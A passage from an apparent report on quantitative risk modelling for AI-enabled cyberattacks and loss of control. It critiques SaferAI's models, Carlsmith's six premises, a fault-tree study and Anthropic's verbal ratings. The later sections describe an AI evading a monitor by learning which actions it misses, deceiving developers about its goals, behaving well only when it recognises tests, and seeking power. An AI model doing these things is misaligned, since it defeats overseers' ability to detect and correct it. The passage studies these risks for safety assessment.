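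To reduce the chance of error, Ord and colleagues recommend having others repeat the calculation, asking a "red team" to argue that the danger is real, and finding separate arguments for the same conclusion. Physicists made three such arguments about the danger from black holes: any black hole would evaporate, one that did not evaporate would probably behave in a way that made it harmless or already visible in nature, and dense stars would not have survived if dangerous black holes could form. A second argument helps only if it could hold when the first one fails. Two AI risk models that use the same benchmark and the same experts would probably fail together, so the second adds little assurance.

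### Ranges of probabilities and when not to give a single number

An analyst who cannot justify a single probability can give a lower and an upper bound, which statisticians call an imprecise probability. In the five-step attack, suppose the experts will say only that each step works between 10% and 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack works between 0.001% and 0.243% of the time, a 243-fold range. If the analyst knows that each step works exactly 20% of the time but not how the steps depend on each other, the whole attack could work anywhere from 0% to 20% of the time. *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk* (2026) takes a similar approach to financial losses, for which institutions can often estimate each loss on its own but not how the losses move together. It looks for the worst total loss consistent with what they know.

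Such ranges reflect the uncertainty but are often too wide to be useful. Murray and colleagues did not use the formal methods because the calculations can be demanding. A simpler option is to sort probabilities into bands that span orders of magnitude, as Wisakanto's framework does. Some participants at Jackson's workshop also thought that analysts should aim for at least the right order of magnitude.

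A regulator still has to decide when the range of estimates is wide. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when a choice is unavoidable, people have to work with rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. If the whole range is below or above the limit, the regulator does not need a more precise estimate. Some comparisons also hold across the whole range. For example, halving the number of attempts halves the expected number of successful attacks, whether or not the steps are independent.

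An analyst should not give a single number when a reasonable change in an untested assumption would reverse the decision. The analyst also should not report a calculated probability alone when it is smaller than the chance that the calculation is wrong. For losses with a heavy tail, the analyst should report the average along with the chance of exceeding the amounts that matter. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage.

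Suppose one group will attempt the five-step attack on a national payment system next year, and the regulator will accept at most a 1% chance of success. The chance is 0.03% if the steps are independent and 6.6% if the hidden factor exists. An analyst who thinks the hidden factor is 10% likely would get an overall chance of 0.7% and could report that the risk is within the limit. But the overall chance exceeds 1% if the hidden factor is more than 15% likely, and hardly anyone could tell 10% from 15% on such a question. The analyst should therefore report the 0.03% and 6.6% results, along with the 15% threshold at which the decision changes, so that the regulator can judge what further evidence is worth gathering.

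## Testing a model of events that have not happened

Insurers can test a model of flood losses against records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can do the same for catastrophic AI risk, because the catastrophes have not happened and there are few good records of near misses. Waiting for enough disasters to test a model would defeat the purpose of building it. Analysts can still look for weaknesses inside the model, test some of its parts, and learn from how well similar models of reactors and spacecraft performed. SaferAI's nine cyber models are a useful test case because SaferAI published the results and, for one scenario, most of the figures behind them.

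### Results of the nine cyber models

For each scenario, Murray and colleagues estimated the yearly damage without AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with an imagined AI that could solve every task in their two benchmarks. They assumed that every attacker made full use of the AI.

With the AI of October 2025, the risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for phishing by hobbyists, because the simulated experts expected AI to write personalised emails and gather information about targets. It fell for ransomware against large businesses and for espionage by leading states. None of the four factors (attackers, attempts, success and damage) contributed most in every scenario, and the number of attempts never contributed most in any. There was no clear sign in the models that AI lets ransomware gangs attack larger victims.

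The two falls are suspicious. The simulated experts predicted that the AI tools of the time would sometimes mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, and small reductions compound, so a 5% drop in each of the four factors lowers the damage by 19%. But part of the fall came from the simulated experts' narrow ranges. Suppose AI raises the most likely cost of an attack from $1 million to $1.2 million, but the range shrinks from $0.5–10 million to $0.8–2 million. The PERT average then drops from $2.4 million to $1.3 million, so in the model, AI nearly halves the damage even though the most likely cost rose.

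Ransomware against small businesses is the only scenario with both kinds of estimate. The human panel expected a much larger increase in risk there than the simulated experts did, and the difference could exceed a factor of ten. The true gap may be wider, because the team used an easier Cybench task to represent current AI for the humans than for the simulated experts. If the other eight scenarios have a similar gap, their results are far below what a human panel would have estimated, and the two estimated decreases in risk might disappear.

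The simulated experts were also very uncertain. For the same scenario with the AI of October 2025, their 90% range for yearly damage was $9 million to $1.7 billion. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but think the results can still help set priorities and judge the direction of a change. The two falls are a reason to be cautious even about direction.

### Dividing the uplift among its causes

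In the invented ransomware example, AI tripled the yearly damage from $240 million to $721 million. How much of that increase is attributed to the extra criminal groups depends on the order in which the analyst changes the factors. Raising the number of groups from 200 to 260 adds $72 million if the analyst does it first, but $166 million if the analyst does it after changing the other three factors.

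Shapley attribution, a method from game theory for dividing a shared gain, averages each factor's effect over every possible order. Murray and colleagues apply it to the logarithm of the damage. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the order stops mattering, and when every factor rises each one's share is simply:

share of factor i = ln(gᵢ) / (ln g₁ + ln g₂ + ln g₃ + ln g₄)

Here *g* is the number by which AI multiplies a factor.

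| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier | Logarithm | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 260 | 1.3 | 0.262 | 24% |
| Attempts per group | 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 0.405 | 37% |
| Chance of success | 12% | 16.8% | 1.4 | 0.336 | 31% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | 1.1 | 0.095 | 9% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Averaging in dollars instead of logarithms gives nearly the same ones.

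Murray and colleagues give a factor a negative share when AI lowers it, and they scale the shares so that their absolute values add up to 100%. If AI doubled the number of groups and halved the damage per attack, the shares would be +50% and −50%, even though the total had not changed. The shares can also be the same whether the total rises by 3% or triples, so they should always appear with the total.

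Attribution can't reveal an error of scale either. If there were really 2,000 groups without AI and 2,600 with it, the damage would be ten times as high and every share would stay the same.

### Finding the guesses that matter

Sensitivity analysis shows which uncertain figures could change the answer. In the simplest version, the analyst varies one factor across its plausible range and holds the others fixed. The ranges below are invented, like the rest of the example.

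| Factor with AI | Estimate | Plausible range | Damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 260 | 150 to 600 | $416 million to $1.66 billion |
| Attempts per group | 15 | 10 to 25 | $481 million to $1.20 billion |
| Chance of success | 16.8% | 12% to 22% | $515 million to $944 million |
| Damage per success | $1.1 million | $0.6 million to $4 million | $393 million to $2.62 billion |

For a regulator with a limit of $1 billion, the chance that an attack succeeds is the only factor that could not push the damage over the limit by itself. More hacking tests would therefore be less useful than better evidence on what an attack costs, although the field spends most of its effort on testing AI models.

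Changing one factor at a time misses the factors' combined effects. With either 320 groups or 20 attempts per group, the damage would stay under $1 billion, but with both it would be $1.18 billion. Murray and colleagues therefore used a broader measure, Borgonovo's delta index, which compares the whole distribution of results with the distribution that remains once one factor is known. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty.

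Jackson and colleagues suggest using two checks as stand-ins for real validation. If the result hardly changes when a parameter varies a lot, an error in that parameter matters less. If different experts' estimates lead to the same ranking of factors, the model is at least coherent. They add that neither finding shows that a model is accurate.

Sensitivity analysis tests the numbers in a model, but it can't detect a missing step. Rasmussen's team could have varied every failure rate in the Reactor Safety Study without discovering the sequence that melted the core at Three Mile Island, because the study did not include it. An unstable result is therefore more informative than a stable one, since it gives a clear reason not to rely on the total.

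### Testing single steps and ordinary losses

Researchers can test some parts of a risk model directly. Jackson and colleagues propose comparing a risk model's estimates with the results of controlled trials, such as studies of how much an AI model helps novice hackers, before adding those results to the risk model. The order matters because analysts can't use a trial to test an estimate they have already adjusted to fit its results.

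A trial needs many people to test a prediction of a modest effect. In the ransomware example, AI raises the chance of gaining administrator rights from 60% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 350 people in each group. For phishing, where success rises from 20% to 36%, they would need about 120 in each group. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues exposed the forecasters' error with only 153 people in total because the error was very large.

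Trials of this kind cannot show how many people will become criminals or how much damage a successful attack will do. To check the model's estimates of these, analysts need to backtest it, giving it only the information available at a past date and comparing its output with what happened next.

Murray and colleagues did a rough check of their baseline for ransomware against small businesses by comparing it with recorded ransom payments. They estimated that 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, that 6.4% succeed, and that each success costs about $0.8 million, for a total of $102 million. About $20 million of that is ransom. Scaling the ransom from the 100 people in those groups to the roughly 3,000 people in the whole trade gave $600 million. Recorded payments in 2024 came to $813 million, so they judged the baseline plausible.

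The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The number of groups cancels out of the calculation because it affects both the $20 million and the 100 people. The team's range for that number was 1 to 40, which would put the yearly damage between about $10 million and $400 million, and the check would have given the same answer for any number in that range. The check also tested only the ransoms, which make up a fifth of the damage, and not the recovery costs, which make up the rest.

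Improving the backtests would require better data. A review that Touzet and colleagues cite found a serious lack of data on cyber losses, especially on rare and costly events. Insurance claims are more reliable than news reports, but the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) reports an estimate that insurance covers only 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents. To estimate total losses, an analyst would have to multiply the claims by about 100, and if insurance actually covered 2%, the result would be twice the real figure. Small businesses are among the least insured, so claims would be least useful for the scenario that SaferAI studied most closely.

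*Risk.net* reported in *Cyber modelling masks scale of potential losses, study finds* that different statistical techniques gave very different loss estimates from the same historical data on financial firms. A model could therefore pass or fail a backtest depending on which technique the team used to measure past losses, so the team should choose one before seeing the result.

A good backtest on ordinary ransomware would support the baseline, but it would provide much weaker evidence about a catastrophe that no one has seen, or about AI better than any that criminals have used.

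### How reactor estimates compare with the accident record

Nuclear engineers have had fifty years to compare their risk models with events. Raju (2014) made this comparison using Bayesian methods in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* and concluded that the accident record rules out the industry's estimates with very high confidence.

Rough arithmetic shows how the comparison works. By the time of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. There had been three major core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. This total counts the three reactors that melted at Fukushima as one accident and leaves out several smaller incidents in which fuel melted.

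| Assumed chance of a core melt per reactor-year | Accidents expected | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (a benchmark that the NRC uses) | 1.45 | 18% |
| 1 in 20,000 (the Reactor Safety Study) | 0.73 | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.05% |

The record is hard to reconcile with the most optimistic figure and fits Rasmussen's somewhat poorly. It took more than three decades to accumulate, and the observed rate of about one in 5,000 is still based on three events.

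The comparison also treats a Soviet reactor of the 1980s and an American one of the 2000s as if they carried the same risk. Apostolakis, a specialist in nuclear risk assessment, objects that this makes global statistics of little value to regulators. American reactors alone, however, had run for about 3,600 reactor-years with one core melt. Rasmussen's estimate implies about a one in six chance of at least one melt in that time, so the American record is not surprising. But a narrower record is a weaker test because it contains fewer accidents.

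Apostolakis adds that risk assessments do not "predict" the future but are meant to evaluate possible accidents and inform decisions. This is a reasonable defence of using a model to compare two designs. But a regulator who uses a model's total risk estimate to show that a plant or an AI system is below a numerical limit is relying on the estimate as a prediction, so it has to be consistent with what has actually happened.

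Near misses provide evidence about how often disasters will happen, without the need to wait for more of them. Suppose plants report three near misses in 1,000 reactor-years, and engineers judge that these had a 1%, a 4% and a 10% chance of ending in a core melt. The expected number of melts is then 0.15, or about one per 6,700 reactor-years. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) made a statistical estimate from such near misses, or precursors, in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*. They argue that risk models need to be supplemented in this way because they are weakest at estimating the absolute level of risk. The method still requires some modelling, since someone has to estimate the 1%, 4% and 10%.

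Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), in *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, first estimated the frequency of core melts from operating experience, including near misses. They then treated the Reactor Safety Study as one expert's opinion and used its figure to update their estimate, allowing for critics' doubts about the study. AI risk modellers could likewise treat their own total risk estimates as one opinion to weigh against operating experience.

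The cyber equivalent of a near miss might be an intruder who reaches a power company's control systems but is removed before causing a blackout. Suppose there were 20 such intrusions a year and analysts thought each had a 2% chance of causing a blackout. They would expect two blackouts in five years, and if there were none, they should suspect that the 2% was too high. To test an AI risk model this way, someone would have to record how far each attacker got and what AI contributed. Companies and the main public databases rarely record this.

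### How the Space Shuttle estimates turned out

When NASA first flew the Shuttle in 1981, it assured the public that the vehicle was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) lists the agency's distrust of probabilistic methods as one cause of the 1986 accident that killed seven astronauts. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported that engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

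*Challenger* broke up on the Shuttle's 25th flight. The managers' estimate of the risk per flight implied a 1 in 4,000 chance of losing a Shuttle within 25 flights, while the engineers' estimate implied a 22% chance. One accident was enough to discredit the managers' estimate, though it could not confirm the engineers' estimate.

NASA later built a detailed risk model, which estimated the risk of losing a Shuttle near the end of the programme at 1 in 85 per flight, with a 90% range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. This match is weak evidence for the model, because the engineers who worked on it already knew about both accidents, and because two losses in 135 flights are compatible with any constant risk from about 1 in 19 to 1 in 560.

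In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a more revealing exercise, NASA used 30 years of experience to estimate how dangerous the early flights had been. It found that the Shuttle had become ten times safer since its first flight, according to a Florida Today report reposted on collectSPACE. Together with the 1 in 85, that implies a risk of roughly 1 in 9 on the first flight, so even the engineers' 1 in 100 was about ten times too low. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 9, the chance of the 24 successful flights before *Challenger* would have been only 6%. The run of successes made the Shuttle look much safer than it was. John Shannon, who managed the programme, said nobody could have known the real risk at the time.

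Other rockets show the same pattern. Cross and Vesely report in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new launch vehicles have failed significantly more often in their early flights than risk models predicted. Those risk models typically describe a mature vehicle, after testing and flight experience have removed many of the faults. AI developers replace their models within months, so an AI model may never reach a comparable stage. An analyst could make the same mistake by using the record of an older, repeatedly patched AI model to estimate how well a new one's safeguards will work.

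### Comparing independently built models

When separate teams model the same risk, comparing their results can expose errors before an accident does. Devanney, a blogger who opposes the current use of nuclear risk assessment, lists five serious plant faults for which both the operator and the NRC calculated the added chance of a core melt. Every pair of figures differed by more than a factor of ten, and one by a factor of 800. Five serious faults are not a representative sample, so they don't justify Devanney's conclusion that both sets of numbers are meaningless. But the two sides were analysing the same faults in the same plants, and AI modellers have much less evidence to work from.

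GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* is the closest thing to an independent check on SaferAI's models. It covers malicious software that spreads by itself and destroys data, as in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017. The main obstacle it identifies is developing "elite exploits", which break into widely used software without the victim doing anything. When a small group of cybersecurity experts and strong forecasters were asked to suppose that AI made this ability widely available, their median estimate of expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

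None of SaferAI's nine scenarios is a worm of this kind, and no sensitivity analysis of those nine models would have revealed the omission. The smallest figure that fits GovAI's description is about a hundred times SaferAI's baseline for ransomware against small businesses. GovAI's survey was a pilot, and its estimates could easily be several times too high, but the missing scenario would still be large.

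GovAI's respondents also estimated the chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, and their median estimate roughly tripled if the ability was widely available. Because this forecast has a specific amount and year, people can score it if they agree on whether the ability was widely available. SaferAI's figures are harder to score because they describe a world in which every attacker makes full use of AI.

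Jackson and colleagues recommend an ensemble, in which analysts compare or average the results of several models with different assumptions. Weather forecasters do this and give more weight to the models that have predicted best, which they can check every day. AI risk modellers have almost no record from which to set the weights, so an average of their models would mostly reflect which models people happened to build.

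Comparing how models rank safeguards is more promising. Two models that ranked five safeguards at random would have a 1 in 120 chance of producing the same order. With three safeguards the chance is 1 in 6, so a match is not very reassuring. Agreement also means little if both teams used the same experts and evidence.

### Recording assumptions and deciding when to update

Every estimate in a risk model depends on assumptions that can go out of date. Jackson and colleagues want modellers to keep a register of these assumptions, listing the evidence for each one and how confident they are in the assumption. SaferAI published enough detail about its small-business ransomware model to show what such a register could look like. The last column below is this report's suggestion.

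| Assumption | Evidence | Reason to review it |
|---|---|---|
| About 700 criminal groups and individuals carry out attacks for the main ransomware brands | One brand had 193 at its peak, and the team guessed the rest | Police shut down a major brand, or more criminals work alone |
| 40% of gangs both lock and steal files | One source, while others suggest a shift towards theft alone | New case data |
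| 30% of victims pay | Two sources, though a third found that at least 56% had paid | A change in the law or in insurance |
| Recovery costs $650,000 | A 2025 survey, while the 2024 edition gave $1.5 million for similar firms | The next edition |
| Defences stay the same | The team expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders | Wide use of AI to detect attacks |

A public register also lets outsiders find mistakes. SaferAI chose a BountyBench task to represent current AI for the human panel. Its rule was to pick the hardest task the panel had considered among the benchmark's 14 easiest. The task it picked is the 13th easiest according to the paper's text but the 16th according to its table. If the table is right, SaferAI should have picked the third-easiest task, which is much easier and would probably lower the panel's estimate for the AI of October 2025.

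The experts at Jackson's workshop did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally agreed that new evidence should trigger updates as well as scheduled ones. Triggers could include a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, a new test result or the failure of a central assumption. SaferAI's human panel cost about $10,000 for one scenario, which is modest for a large developer. The panel also took eight weeks, which is a bigger problem because a developer may release another model in that time.

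### How the October 2025 estimates have aged

The results SaferAI labelled "current" were partly out of date when published. The BountyBench score of 12.5% came from an OpenAI system that other researchers had tested months earlier, and nobody had added newer models to the public results. Converting the score into a position on the difficulty scale introduced more error. The system had solved the tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. SaferAI assumed it could solve every task up to the 14th, which credited it with 12 tasks it had failed and ignored three harder ones it had solved.

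AI has since moved far beyond that level. The strongest models of late 2026 can take over a hardened simulated company network unaided, so SaferAI's column for an AI that solves every benchmark task is now probably the better guide. For small-business ransomware, the simulated experts' estimate of the most likely yearly damage rises from $103 million to $196 million in that column, and the top of the 90% range rises from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion. The team presented this level of AI as a hypothetical future, and models roughly reached it in about a year. The team deserves credit for including the column, but it is the highest level on the scale.

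Some of the reasoning has held up less well than the numbers. The simulated experts predicted less damage from espionage because they thought AI would hinder skilled attackers. They also doubted that AI could help much with sophisticated exploits against large infrastructure. Both judgements look out of date because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did original security research on the simulated network, although neither test involved state hackers or a power grid.

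Records of actual attacks do not yet show a matching surge. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) says that incident frequency stabilised in several markets in 2025, which the insurer credits to better resilience and AI-driven detection. The average cost of a data breach in the United States reached a record of more than $10.2 million. Chubb sells insurance against these losses and its figures cover a different mix of incidents, so they are a rough check at best, but they do count against the assumption that defences do not improve.

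SaferAI's models assume that all attackers use AI fully, so stable damage figures would not refute them. If AI triples the damage done by attackers who use it fully, but only a tenth of attackers do, total damage rises by 20%. Ordinary fluctuations could easily hide a rise of that size. In the surveys that SaferAI used, the average cost of recovering from ransomware fell by 46% between 2024 and 2025. But if nearly all attackers had adopted AI and damage had still not risen much, that would be strong evidence against the threefold estimate.

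The team could make its next estimates easier to test by also forecasting ordinary losses. Before 2027, for example, it could publish a range for that year's ransomware payments, along with its assumptions about how many gangs use AI and how quickly companies improve their defences. One year's result would not validate the models, but a large forecasting error would show which of those assumptions to examine first.

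## Modelling loss of control and other harms with no record

SaferAI was able to build its ransomware model on records of past ransomware. Modellers have no such records for loss of control, because no AI system has yet escaped human direction on a scale that harmed a whole society. The baseline, which is the risk if nobody used AI, is zero, so they can't estimate the risk by multiplying the baseline by the uplift from AI. They also have no agreed list of the steps that would lead to loss of control.

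The AI system may also act against the safeguards. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an AI system, unlike a stuck reactor valve, can find and exploit ways to fail that its designers never listed. They compare modelling this risk to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Suppose a monitor catches 99 of every 100 harmful actions in testing. If a faulty program took ten harmful actions at random, the monitor would almost certainly catch at least one. A system that had worked out which actions the monitor misses could get all ten past it, even though the monitor's test result would be the same.

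### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke the problem into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. His argument concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or persuasion.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
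|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that would not seek power against people's wishes is much harder than building ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
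| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was not confident in these numbers. The total ranged from about 1% with low values for the premises to about 40% with high values, and the central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the central estimate to more than 10%.

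AI progress since then bears mostly on the first two premises. Setting both to 100% would raise the original 5% only to 9.9%, so most of the disagreement has to be about the next three. Carlsmith gave the third only 40%, partly because developers might manage to train out most of the bad behaviour they can observe. His doubts about the fourth and fifth came mainly from expecting smaller failures to come first and people to respond to them.

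### Too low or too high

Some critics think that a long chain of premises makes the estimated probability of catastrophe too low. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% gets at most 53% from six premises and 35% from ten, however strong the evidence. People also struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may give the later ones too low a probability. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false.

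Carlsmith accepted the last point and would have raised the estimate by a percentage point or two for it, but replied to the others that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen. As a check, Carlsmith recast the argument as three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. The match offers little reassurance, because Carlsmith chose the second set of figures to be consistent with the first.

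A related complaint is that the argument lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when it could list what must go right to prevent one. Someone who knows nothing and assigns 50% to every item would put the chance of catastrophe at 1.6% if six things must go wrong to cause it, but at 98.4% if six things must go right to prevent it. The first framing suits a world that usually corrects its mistakes, and the second suits a world in which one careless developer among many is enough to cause disaster. Arithmetic can't settle which framing to use, because the choice is itself a judgement about the risk.

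Other critics think the probabilities assigned to the premises are too high. Detailed stories about the future are usually wrong, and Carlsmith admitted that he shared this doubt and had discussed the subject mostly with people who already worried about it. Warnings also tend to describe what will happen if nobody acts, and readers can mistake them for forecasts. High-profile accidents led some countries to build far fewer nuclear plants, and an AI disaster could provoke a similar reaction.

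The chain already allows for this, with a 35% chance that the fourth premise fails and a 60% chance that the fifth does. Carlsmith also listed ways the correction could fall short. AI might improve too quickly for people to learn from failures, systems might behave well until open defiance paid off, or cautious developers might lose out to reckless ones. The critics are right that people react to disasters, but nobody has evidence on whether 35% and 60% are the right allowances.

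In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff estimates risk from how often comparable things have happened, rather than from a set of premises. The paper considers superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI). Depending on the comparison, the estimated chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from one in 10,000 to one in six. The expected share of humanity's resources that it would control is 5% to 60%.

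One of the comparisons is with earlier inventions that seemed threatening, none of which has wiped out humanity. Under a standard neutral starting assumption, after *n* such inventions the chance that the next one will wipe out humanity is 0.5 / (*n* + 1). Counting seven broad categories of invention gives 6.3%, and counting 80 separate inventions gives 0.6%. The historical record is the same in both cases, so the tenfold gap comes from how the analyst counts. Freitas-Groff offers the figures as a place to start, and they show what someone with a confident view has to believe. Very high estimates depend heavily on comparing AI with the arrival of humans among other animals.

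### An interactive model and a fault tree

A team of modellers later turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive program. Users set the six probabilities with sliders, compare them with the answers of experts who reviewed the original report, and decide how much weight to give historical comparisons. The median reviewer's figures imply a 9.15% chance of catastrophe, but the reviewers' estimates varied enormously.

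The program can also replace each probability with a spread of possible values. As the spread widens around Carlsmith's figures, the median result falls from 5% to about 0.75%, but the average, which is the overall chance of catastrophe, hardly moves. For example, suppose that each of two premises has a probability of either 10% or 90%, and that both values are equally likely. The product is 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, so the median is 9% but the average is 25%, the same as for two premises at 50%. One analyst had concluded from a similar drop that the risk was lower than people thought, but a lower median doesn't show this when the average stays the same.

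Participants at a workshop on the program found that the third premise covers very different cases. If safe systems are hard to build, a careful developer might still have built one and be using it for defence, or every system might be unsafe. Anyone estimating the probability of the later premises has to average over these cases in their head.

The program at least displays the disagreement, whereas a fault-tree study posted in June 2026 gives a much more confident estimate, a 12.8% chance of losing control by 2070, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. Its bow-tie diagram has six threats, each with two or three barriers against it. For example, the study gives a 20% chance that an AI system deceives its developers about its goals, and failure rates of 60%, 50% and 45% for the three barriers against this, so the path contributes 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45, or 2.7%. The study adds up the six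 paths and runs a Monte Carlo simulation.

The interval is narrow because the simulation draws each of the 23 inputs separately, so a high value for one usually cancels a low value for another. The study's published inputs give very different results under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|
| Every input at its best guess | 12.4% |
| All inputs vary separately (the study's 90% interval) | 11.3% to 14.4% |
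| The six threats are all at their lowest or all at their highest | 8.2% to 17.9% |
| All 23 inputs are at their lowest or highest | 4.3% to 30% |
| Best guesses, but the barriers on each path fail together as often as their failure rates allow | 38% |

The third row comes from the study's own sensitivity analysis, and both ends of it lie outside the 90% interval. The inputs are quite likely to err in the same direction, because they come from a small group of writers, including Carlsmith, who read one another's work. For many inputs, the study notes that it found no direct figure and inferred one. The interval therefore mostly reflects the narrow ranges chosen for the inputs and a simulation that treated them as unrelated. The study presents the interval as a sign of robustness. It also cites its agreement with expert surveys as support, although it used some of those surveys to set the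 inputs.

The study makes a plainer error in its estimate of severity. Its formula multiplies severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control, which gives an average of 1.85 on a ten-point scale. The study reports this as the average severity once control has been lost, and concludes that safety measures would contain most of the harm. Dividing 1.85 by 12.8% gives about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up six consequences that can happen together. So the study gives no reason to think the harm would be mild.

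The 12.8% is also an estimate of a different risk from Carlsmith's 5%. It covers outcomes from economic breakdown to extinction, and a fifth of it comes from people misusing AI that works as intended, which Carlsmith left out.

### Estimates in words

SaferAI once planned to extend its numerical method to loss of control. In the public exchange about its cyber models, its critic argued that modelling could help much less with loss of control than it had with nuclear reactors. The team agreed and said it was now taking a very different, more qualitative approach to that risk. It did not accept the same argument for cyberattacks, where it thought it could still construct plausible paths to harm.

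Anthropic already assesses the risk largely in words rather than numbers. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. One is that Anthropic's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Another is that severe, undetected misalignment across most situations is "very unlikely". The company thinks that if such misalignment did exist, the resulting catastrophe would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

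This is a risk model that uses words instead of probabilities, and the words are hard to multiply. If "very unlikely" means 1% and the safeguards work 60% of the time, the chance of catastrophe by that route is 0.4%. If it means 10% and they work 55% of the time, which also seems a fair reading, the chance is 4.5%.

Verbal estimates also make it hard to see how the evidence combines. Four arguments support the "very unlikely" claim, but two of them conclude only that hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" and the other two that it is "unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger conclusion only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could undermine several of the arguments at once, and Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that the model may recognise tests more than Anthropic believes.

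Verbal ratings are also poor at showing change. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in October 2025. In a later report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated it "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it did not think posed significant risks at that level of ability but would be unacceptable with more capable models. By August the rating had risen to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Readers can tell that the risk rose both times, but not by how much.

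Outsiders have had only limited ways to check the ratings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but not the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

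In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher did give a probability, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. This doesn't necessarily contradict the company's "low" rating, because the report rates particular models and the researcher was talking about AI in general. But readers can't compare the two without knowing what probability "low" stands for and over what period.

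Describing likelihood in words is still better than giving an interval like the fault-tree study's, but the words would be more useful with wide ranges attached. For example, "very unlikely" could mean 0.1% to 5%, and the company could say in advance which test result would lead it to raise the upper figure.

### Harms without an event

Carlsmith's fourth premise requires more than $1 trillion of damage on the way to catastrophe. Participants at the workshop on the interactive program thought this fitted some scenarios badly. An AI system that seemed trustworthy might gain power legally, as companies and governments handed it more and more decisions. No disaster would occur along the way, so an analyst looking for one would give this scenario a low probability even if it led to the same catastrophe.

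Many social harms have no single damaging event either. Suppose an AI assistant with ten million users wins an extra 100,000 votes for the politician its owner prefers. Those votes could decide an election with a margin of 50,000 but not one with a margin of two million. No single conversation looks like an attack, and most of the users might have voted the same way regardless. SaferAI's equation uses a number of attempts, a chance of success and a damage per success, and it is unclear what any of these would be here. The baseline is also hard to establish, because advertisers, newspapers and friends already change people's minds and there is no agreed way to measure their influence. Jackson and colleagues note that manipulation also lacks a standard catalogue of steps.

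Slow harms are hard to model mainly because they involve feedback, which a model built as a chain of events leaves out. System dynamics represents feedback by tracking quantities that build up or drain away, and how the level of one changes the flow of another. In an invented example, 5% of a local newspaper's readers switch each year to AI summaries of the news. The newspaper cuts its reporting staff in line with its readership, and each 1% of staff lost drives away another 0.5% of the remaining readers every year.

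| Year | Readers left without feedback | Readers left with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 86% | 78% |
| 5 | 77% | 51% |
| 8 | 66% | 13% |

In the last column, the town has almost no readers left to pay for reporters who might notice a corrupt contract. Nobody attacked the paper, and the harm didn't happen on any particular day. The model also shows that help would be cheapest at the start. Paying to keep all the reporters from then on would hold the yearly loss of readers at 5%, whereas by the eighth year the paper is losing 44% of its remaining readers annually.

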